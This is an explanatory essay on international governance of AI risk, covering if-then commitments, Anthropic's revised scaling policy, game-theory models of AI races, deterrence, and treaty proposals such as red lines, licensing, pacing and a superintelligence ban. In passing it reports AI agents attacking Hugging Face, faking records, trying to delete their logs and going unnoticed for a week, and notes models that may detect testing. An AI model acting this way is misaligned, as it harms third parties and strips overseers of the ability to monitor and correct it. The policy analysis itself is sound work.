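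Engineers in other industries often write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Requiring a safety case is more realistic than requiring proof, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides whether the argument is good enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a forecast of AI takeover is controversial. This objection has some force against a permanent prohibition but less against a duty to test, since people who reject the forecast may still want to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

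### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing so that shocks do less damage. Many of the measures are useful however AI turns out: early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for software makers who use AI to find their own flaws. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their publication. They think it would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread, and that it would leave society relying on a single safeguard.

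*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The paper argues that an intervention needs more justification if it is based on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals might use it. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some of this software. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

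They also say that cybersecurity improved after the first internet worms because people fixed software and paid for reports of flaws, without anyone restricting access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and cooperate. A policy that depends on competent government everywhere is open to the same objection they raise against nonproliferation, that it isn't feasible.

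The main argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that people can't recover from some harms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. If one of those capabilities is enough to kill everyone, adaptation comes too late.

Suppose resilience halves every harm that society can recover from and does not reduce the rest. If recoverable harms make up 80% of the expected loss, resilience removes 40% of it. If they make up only 10%, it removes 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to be mostly recoverable, so resilience is the obvious choice for them. Bengio mostly fears harms that society could not recover from, which resilience would not reduce.

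The disagreement is a little narrower than this suggests, because some preparation can keep a bad incident from becoming permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes recoverable incidents from unrecoverable ones, and recommends work now on the physical and institutional conditions that make it possible to contain a runaway system. It warns that stopping such a system might require shutting down critical infrastructure. That would be easier for a country that had prepared to manage for a week without its data centres.

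The two approaches conflict most over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor count open release as a form of resilience, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend open release cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

### If-then commitments

A government or company can take a middle course between acting now and waiting by deciding in advance what evidence would make it act. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary until they are. His main example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice from it and that terrorists couldn't steal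 it.

A commitment to introduce protections if tests detect a specified AI capability should appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, that capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is imminent expects protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that these commitments needn't slow development while their conditions are unmet.

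The tests are hard to do well because nobody should run the ideal experiment, which would give amateurs a model and see whether they could build the weapon. Researchers rely instead on substitutes like the laboratory trial with a harmless virus. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety margin, so that the protections take effect when a model gets close to the threshold.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Results have been mixed. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led a rewrite of its policy, which he explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it forced busy teams across the company to cooperate.

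He also describes a "grey zone" that he and others had underestimated. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months and a large trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original idea depended on a model crossing a fairly clear line. In the grey zone there is no such line, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A company has to stop if it must show that its models are safe, but it can carry on, possibly for years, if it only has to stop once somebody shows that they are dangerous.

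In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report two of its reasons: a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund were dismayed at first, but came to think that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also valued Anthropic's new regular risk reports, though these rely largely on the company's own account. Critics discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were less forgiving, and one wrote that a promise isn't a commitment if you can change it at any time.

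The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so it wasn't a sudden attempt to avoid an awkward test result. But outsiders can't be sure of this, which is a good reason not to let the company that would have to stop at a threshold also change it.

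### Whether the incidents of 2026 met a trigger

OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, sorted dangerous capabilities into levels and barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. These ratings don't prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because the 2024 rule applied to scores after safeguards, and companies revise these documents. But someone who had read the framework in 2024 could reasonably have expected such a rating to halt development.

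The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because agents actually carried it out, while the tripwires Karnofsky described are all capabilities, which developers look for in tests. A commitment based only on what a model can do doesn't specify how to respond to such an attack.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes asking what commitments people would have written a few years ago. Its imagined commitment from 2020 calls for a pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that AI has now done this and that companies should therefore stop. The agents that faked records and tried to delete their logs clearly met that condition. But it is easy to write a condition after the event. A sceptic in 2020 might have required injuries, or a system that people tried and failed to shut down, and nothing in 2026 would have met either condition.

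Anyone who thinks the summer's events didn't justify strong measures can usefully write down now what would justify them, who would judge whether it had happened, and what would follow. If no incident short of the catastrophe itself would be enough, waiting for evidence amounts to deciding not to act.

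## Whether the risk requires countries to act together

A government that decides the risk from AI justifies acting now still has to decide whether to act alone. Countries have to act together only if they can't deal with a danger well enough separately. Heart disease, for example, is a serious risk, but no country needs a treaty to treat it. People who want an international agreement on AI argue that countries can't manage its risks separately, because an AI disaster in one country could harm people everywhere and because whoever slows down alone loses ground to competitors.

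### Harm that crosses borders

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a safety measure costs a country 10 units and prevents expected harm worth 30 units around the world. If only a fifth of that harm would have fallen on the country, it would spend 10 to avoid 6 and has no selfish reason to pay. If five countries that each faced a fifth of the harm split the cost, each would spend 2 to avoid 6.

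A public good benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, so everyone is tempted to let someone else pay. One person can also enjoy it without leaving less for others. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) applies the idea to AI. He argues that misuse, concentration of power and loss of control are global risks, and that societies will flourish alongside AI only if people recognise this and manage the technology as a global public good. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he made the same case in a talk, saying that advanced AI should not be left solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry.

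Safety fits the economists' definition of a public good well. If nobody releases an engineered virus, everyone is protected. An AI model doesn't fit it, because the owner can refuse people access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. So calling AI itself a public good means proposing who should control it and who should benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, applies the term to safety, which is easier to defend.

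Bengio's three risks differ in how readily they cross borders. A contagious virus or a program that copies itself would spread between countries. Concentration of power may start within one country, with a government that uses AI against its own opponents, and a treaty signed by that government wouldn't obviously help those opponents. Concentration of power becomes an international problem when a country can use AI to dominate others. Bengio (2024) warned in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system could exploit its intellectual power.

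The externality argument is weaker than it looks for the very worst outcomes. A large country has enough people to justify spending heavily to prevent extinction, even if it cares nothing for foreigners. But its own precautions can't protect it from developers elsewhere. Suppose five developers in five countries each independently have a 2% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is about 9.6% a year. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, it falls only to 7.8%, but if all five halve their own risk, it falls to 4.9%.

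One country can sometimes protect everyone, for instance by inventing a vaccine and giving it away. Bengio's Scientist AI could offer similar protection, but only if careless developers adopted it too.

### A game between two countries

The other reason for acting together is competition. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the leading American companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. The same problem can arise between countries.

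Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing to build the most powerful AI. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither has to be stupid or malicious for this to happen. Promising to hold back doesn't help, since each does better by breaking the promise.

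So far the game leaves out the danger that people are warning about. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Racing alone now pays

4 × (1 − *q*),

which is less than 3 once *q* is above 25%. Past that point, neither country wants to abandon mutual restraint. Game theorists call such an outcome, in which nobody can gain by changing course alone, a Nash equilibrium.

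But mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium too. If B is racing, the danger exists whatever A does, and A gets 2 × (1 − *q*) by racing and half that by holding back. Two governments could both understand that mutual restraint would be better for them and still race because each expects the other to.

Whether A should hold back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. Some algebra shows that restraint is the better choice for A if that probability is above

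(1 − *q*) ÷ 3*q*.

If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, A needs to be about 78% confident in B. At 40% it needs to be 50% confident, and at 50% only 33%. A therefore needs less trust in B as the risk rises, but it still needs some.

But both countries have to be afraid. Suppose A puts *q* at 40% and B puts it at 5%. B expects 3.8 from racing alone, so it races. A knows this and races too, even though it thinks the race is very dangerous. This is a practical reason for the joint scientific assessments that Bengio has led. If both governments accept the same evidence, they may both want to keep an agreement that neither would have kept otherwise. Each also has to know that the other accepts the evidence, which is close to what John Schulman valued in the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

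The 25% threshold follows from the chosen scores and isn't an estimate. It depends on scoring a catastrophe as 0, only 2 points worse than an ordinary race. If a catastrophe scores −100, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a *q* of about 1%, and the 5% that the median AI researcher gave would be more than enough. If the catastrophe stays at 0 but a country values sole victory at 10, the threshold rises to 70%, so a government that wants to dominate the world would have to see a much higher risk before it preferred an agreement.

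The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which seems wrong because a second developer could also cause an accident. Suppose again that a catastrophe scores −100, and that one country racing creates a 5% risk. The other country then does better by staying out if joining would raise the total risk above about 5.9%. So a country that took extinction seriously enough could have a selfish reason to slow down even if its rival didn't. Advocates of coordination tend to overlook this. But governments may fear a rival's victory far more than they would if it were worth a payoff of 1 to them. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists both economic and military decline from adopting AI too slowly and war caused by the race itself as dangers.

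### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Real races can have more than two competitors, who know something about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a race. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.

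Two other quantities matter. One is the number of teams, *n*. The other is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is

1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or zero if that comes out negative. More teams and more enmity make it worse. A larger *µ* makes it better, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

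Here is what the formulas give when *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What teams know | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams, with nothing else changed, cuts the 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects could make the teams mind less who wins.

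Adding rivals sometimes makes disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents than against one. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Oddly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams can see each other's capabilities, because the leader knows how close the runner-up is and drops precautions to stay ahead. With full enmity, a capability lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. This complicates any agreement, because countries need information to check that others are complying. But the danger comes from knowing how close the rivals are, and inspectors could in principle confirm that a laboratory was following the safety rules without revealing how good its models were. Armstrong and colleagues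 also point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Their model does not include treaties or the option for a team to drop out. They present agreements as a possible way to escape the equilibrium, but the model does not address whether anyone would keep them.

### A lead instead of an agreement

The same model gives some support to the main alternative to a treaty, which is to put the most careful country far ahead. A leader with a large margin has room to be careful, so this might make AI safer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a version of this strategy. It says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls on advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

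Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting America to be ahead of China in AI. The first is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The second is that authoritarian governments have been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they led. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results. A US government body found that, under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when America is well ahead.

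If a rival can secretly break an agreement, the country that keeps its word ends up with the worst payoff. This is a serious risk, and its size depends on how well countries can verify each other's compliance. In the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) accused Anthropic of helping a rival, even though the plan did not depend on China's consent.

That plan comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. Now, he argued, "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. However, slowing down uses up a lead. Bengio estimated in April that the best Chinese models were about six months behind. A country that is six months ahead and delays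 itself by a year ends up six months behind, unless its rival slows down too. Even a lead of 12 to 24 months would barely cover the delay Amodei wants. Unsurprisingly, the last of his three steps is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

A lead over China also doesn't widen the gaps between American companies. In the Oxford model, a leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is of its nearest rival, and Anthropic's nearest rival may well be OpenAI.

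In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that nobody has explained which capabilities the United States must lead in, how long the lead must last, or how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. It might well race harder or become more hostile, and in the Oxford model greater enmity increases the danger.

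His last question, the hardest for Anthropic, is why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. Bengio (2026) thinks it wouldn't. In *Bengio*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, he rejects both the argument that America must build such AI before China does and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build such systems safely. A lead is a good answer to the fear that the wrong people will control AI, but it does little to address the fear that nobody will.

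### Deterrence

Countries may believe each other's threats even if they don't trust each other's promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. Because each state knows this in advance, none makes the bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

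In the two-country game without any catastrophe, suppose B sabotages A's project with probability *d*, and a sabotaged racer gets 1 instead of 4. Racing alone then gives A an expected payoff of 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 if *d* is above a third. Neither country has to promise anything, and A doesn't need to believe that AI is dangerous, only that B is likely enough to sabotage its project.

But B has to notice the project first. Dangerous AI research could take place in a data centre that looks like any other, which would make it harder to detect than a missile test. B also has to decide when to strike. If capabilities improve gradually, there may be no obvious moment, and a government that guesses wrong either acts too late or starts a war over a false alarm. To avoid that, the rivals would have to tell each other what they would regard as a provocation, which is already a modest form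 of coordination.

Deterrence also doesn't address a large part of the risk. It can discourage a government from making a deliberate bid for power, but it can't prevent harm that nobody decided to cause. Threatening OpenAI wouldn't have stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face, because nobody at the company decided to attack, and nobody there knew about it for over a week.

Both sides appeal to nuclear history. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that it shows the world can put guardrails around a dangerous technology, since many nations have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. A believer in deterrence can cite the same fact, because the weapons and the treaties coexisted for most of that time. Bengio's letter recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that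 within a year the plan had failed, "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". That outcome is the bad equilibrium of the two-country game, and it held even though everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

### How many countries, and for which measures

Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to develop frontier AI. If that is right, the two governments could slow frontier development by themselves, and an agreement between two countries is much easier to reach than one among 190.

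An agreement between two countries wouldn't cover everything. Anthropic credits companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands in its account of the American lead in chips, so a limit on computing power would need their governments' help. Misuse doesn't require a frontier laboratory, since criminals already use cheap open models. Other countries also bear the risk without having a say in it. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". This is an argument about fairness, and a fair process could well be slow. Starting with two countries and adding the rest later would be a reasonable compromise, provided the two didn't use the head start to write rules that favor themselves.

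Many useful measures don't need another country's consent. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Amodei that governments should require outside testing of powerful models and be able to block any that pose an unacceptable risk. A single government could pass that law. The steps in Amodei's September plan are roughly ordered by how much cooperation they need, and only the third involves China. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Limits on the speed of progress require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

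It seems right to divide the problem by how much each measure slows developers down. Testing, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft cost a developer some money but don't slow it much, so a country can require them on its own and lose little. A country that slowed development on its own would lose more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a good deal that the US government could do by itself, but it also wants the government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

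Liability law, which Tucker and colleagues prefer, has a different limit. A company can't pay out more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion and its product might do $10 trillion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit makes it account for at most a tenth of the harm. Foreign victims may struggle to collect anything, and after an extinction nobody can sue. Liability is therefore a bad remedy for the disasters Bengio fears most, though it is a good one for incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

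### Whether the race is a choice

Some critics think talk of a race between nations mainly serves AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and describes the race as a contest for market share and investors' cash. He adds that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company was in the lead and preparing to go public.

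The commercial pressure is real. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their chief executives called for a slowdown. But if rivalry between American companies determines how fast AI is developed, the American government can do a lot about it without China's agreement. A company that responds to every proposed rule by citing China is treating a problem that one government could solve as one that requires both.

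Bengio goes further, telling the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of choices, and that everyone loses in it. Restraint is always available, as he says, but whether it makes sense for one company depends on the payoffs. If catastrophe is unlikely, a company's payoff drops from 2 to 1 when it slows down and its rival doesn't. Both companies are worse off if they both race than if they both hold back, but one that races alone and avoids disaster comes out ahead. Bengio's claim fits much better if the risk is high and both sides know it. Then each races only because it expects the other to, and the race could end without either side's interests changing.

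In his October letter he concedes that investors' demands, the pursuit of profit and a belief in the race all limit what chief executives can do. He asks researchers who put safety first to leave. Their departure would make racing more expensive for the companies, which depend on scarce staff.

Fauchet reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an alternative in which developers agree on common capability limits and do not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Fauchet doubts that a voluntary agreement can work, because voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". Given the numbers in the table, he is right unless the companies believe that the danger is large.

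A government can change those numbers. Suppose it fines every company that races 1.5 points. A company that races alone then gets 2.5 instead of 4, and companies that all race get 0.5 each instead of 2, so each does better by holding back whatever the others do, even if it doesn't trust them or fear AI. The race between companies in one country is therefore a much easier problem than the race between countries, because nobody can fine the United States and China. They would have to agree on the penalties themselves, and each would need a way to tell whether the other was racing.

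## What countries are being asked to agree on

How closely two rivals need to watch each other depends on what they have promised. A country that stops contributing to a joint scientific report does little harm, but one that secretly trains a superintelligence while its rival holds back could gain a decisive advantage. Proposals for an AI agreement range between these extremes, and the table lists them from least to most demanding.

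| Proposal | What a country would have to do | Threats it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Nominate experts and give them evidence | All three, indirectly |
| Incident reporting | Make companies report AI incidents, and warn other countries | Misuse, loss of control |
| Common testing standards | Make developers run agreed tests and share the results | Misuse, loss of control |
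| Red lines | Outlaw particular abilities or uses, and enforce the law | Depends on the line |
| Licensing | Forbid frontier AI without a demonstration of safety and insurance | Misuse, loss of control |
| Pacing | Hold all its developers to an agreed speed or ceiling | Loss of control |
| Ban on superintelligence | Stop the largest training runs and some research, and admit inspectors | Loss of control, domination by whoever builds it first |

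Few of the proposals do much about the concentration of power, and the stricter ones could make it worse.

### Sharing evidence and warnings

Countries already share assessments of AI through the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to also work together on managing automated AI research and on the technical means of verification. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

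Shared evidence can make two governments more prepared to keep a stricter agreement later, even though a report itself restrains nobody. A more practical weakness is that outside scientists mostly see what companies choose to publish.

Mandatory incident reporting would give them more information, and all four speakers who briefed the Security Council in September 2026 wanted more openness about incidents. Bengio proposed a shared reporting system, and Clément Delangue proposed full agent records. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security.

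A detailed account of how an AI system broke into a network is also useful to attackers, and it shows a rival how capable the system is. Countries could handle these accounts the way software companies usually handle security flaws, by privately warning the people at risk and publishing the details once a fix is available.

Incidents that a company hasn't noticed are harder to deal with. OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face about a week after the attack, and announced it two days later. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the announcement forward by one day. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents.

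### Common tests

Sam Altman mainly asked the UN Security Council for common standards. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he wanted them to cover capability tests, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Two days earlier, his company, OpenAI, had published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, with the United States in the lead.

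In July, Altman had suggested an incentive for joining. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. That offer is attractive to a country without its own frontier developer, but much less so to China. It would also give the US government influence over everyone who came to depend on American models, which is awkward because Altman told the Council that concentration of power was one of his two main worries.

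Amodei worried mainly about misuse and loss of control, and he asked for common global standards for testing models for both risks. He also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments.

The main objection is that companies would help to write the tests their own products have to pass. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Schulze and Stoddart (2026) note in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. Neither had offered to stop, so this broke no promise, but it shows that a company can make a general commitment to caution while changing little about what it does.

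Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have the same kind of access as a company's employees, report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could inspect how developers train a model as well as how it performs on tests, which matters if the model can tell when it is being tested. But they need the right to choose what to examine, which METR did not have when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

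Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, the first of these standards would stop frontier AI, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second allows some risk, and a common standard would have to specify how much.

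### Red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced one of the first detailed lists of red lines. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, the participants wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
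- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they added that red lines should take account of both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. Two months later, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to governments, but the organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that people can't shut down immediately. The suggested ban on mass surveillance is one of the few proposals that deal directly with concentration of power.

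Red lines are easy to support while they are vague. Amodei told the Council that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Whether that breaks the first Beijing rule depends on what counts as human approval. Approval could mean that a person checks every change, or that someone starts a month of automated work and reads the summary. The rule on cyberattacks is clear enough that several models on sale have probably broken it. Governments that adopted it today would have to get those models withdrawn or accept that strong safeguards are enough.

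Supporters can reply that other treaties have turned broad prohibitions into precise ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists chemicals and sets declaration and inspection requirements according to the chemical and the quantity. An AI red line would similarly need a test, someone to run it, and a consequence for failing.

The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests starting with something nobody wants to defend, such as using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans making these weapons by any method, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. A new ban would add something only if it also obliged countries to make AI developers refuse dangerous requests and protect their models from theft. Even then, it would not address loss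 of control over AI. Its main value might be to give rival governments practice in working together.

### Licences and insurance

Bengio proposed to the Council that governments license frontier AI and require a demonstration of safety. This goes further than a red line because it covers dangers that nobody has listed. In June 2026, Amodei moved partway towards this by proposing compulsory outside testing, which would let governments "block or deter deployment" of a model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

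Bengio's rule differs in that it would cover training as well as deployment. This matters because a rule that applied only to deployment would not have covered most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

A country can license its own developers, but some may move to one with looser rules. Under the proposal, countries would therefore agree to a common minimum standard, and perhaps also to keep unlicensed models out of their markets.

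Bengio also wants compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers can't pay for the worst disasters. When the United States began licensing commercial nuclear plants in the 1950s, insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage a serious accident might cause. In 1957 Congress capped the operators' liability and promised public money. Insurance is better suited to accidents on the scale of a large cyberattack.

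Critics of licensing also worry that only the biggest companies could afford it, which would concentrate power. Altman told the Council that standards should not entrench established companies and should support both open and closed developers. A government could require licences only for the models that are most expensive to train, since a company that can pay for the training can probably pay for the safety tests too. This doesn't help developers of open models much, because they can't guarantee how other people will use a model once they have published it.

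### Pacing

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

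He wants limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", agreed first among democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian states. He is not asking companies to stop training. But such limits would require an agreed way to measure AI progress, and there isn't one.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to adopt common capability limits and has suggested perplexity as the measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, so a limit would be a score that no developer goes below. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for agreed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may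 become, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan pointed out in a reply on 4 December that the results aren't comparable, because each lab measures perplexity on its own private code. That seems fixable, since an outside body could keep a secret test set. His more serious objection is that perplexity describes a model after it has learned to predict text in pretraining but before reinforcement learning, which also improves it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score from pretraining but rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put their effort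 into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

He is probably right, because reinforcement learning is the training stage in which cheating can score higher than honest work. An agreement on pacing would therefore need several measures, and evaluators who could tell when a company was improving its models in a way that none of the measures captured.

### A ban until two conditions hold

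The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that would last until both scientists and the public were satisfied. Several groups have tried to write legal text for a ban like this. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades.

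MIRI's researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members could keep using today's AI. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what frontier models already use, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also gather AI chips into facilities that inspectors can watch, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each major power would use its own intelligence services for much of the checking, so the agreement wouldn't depend on a powerful central agency.

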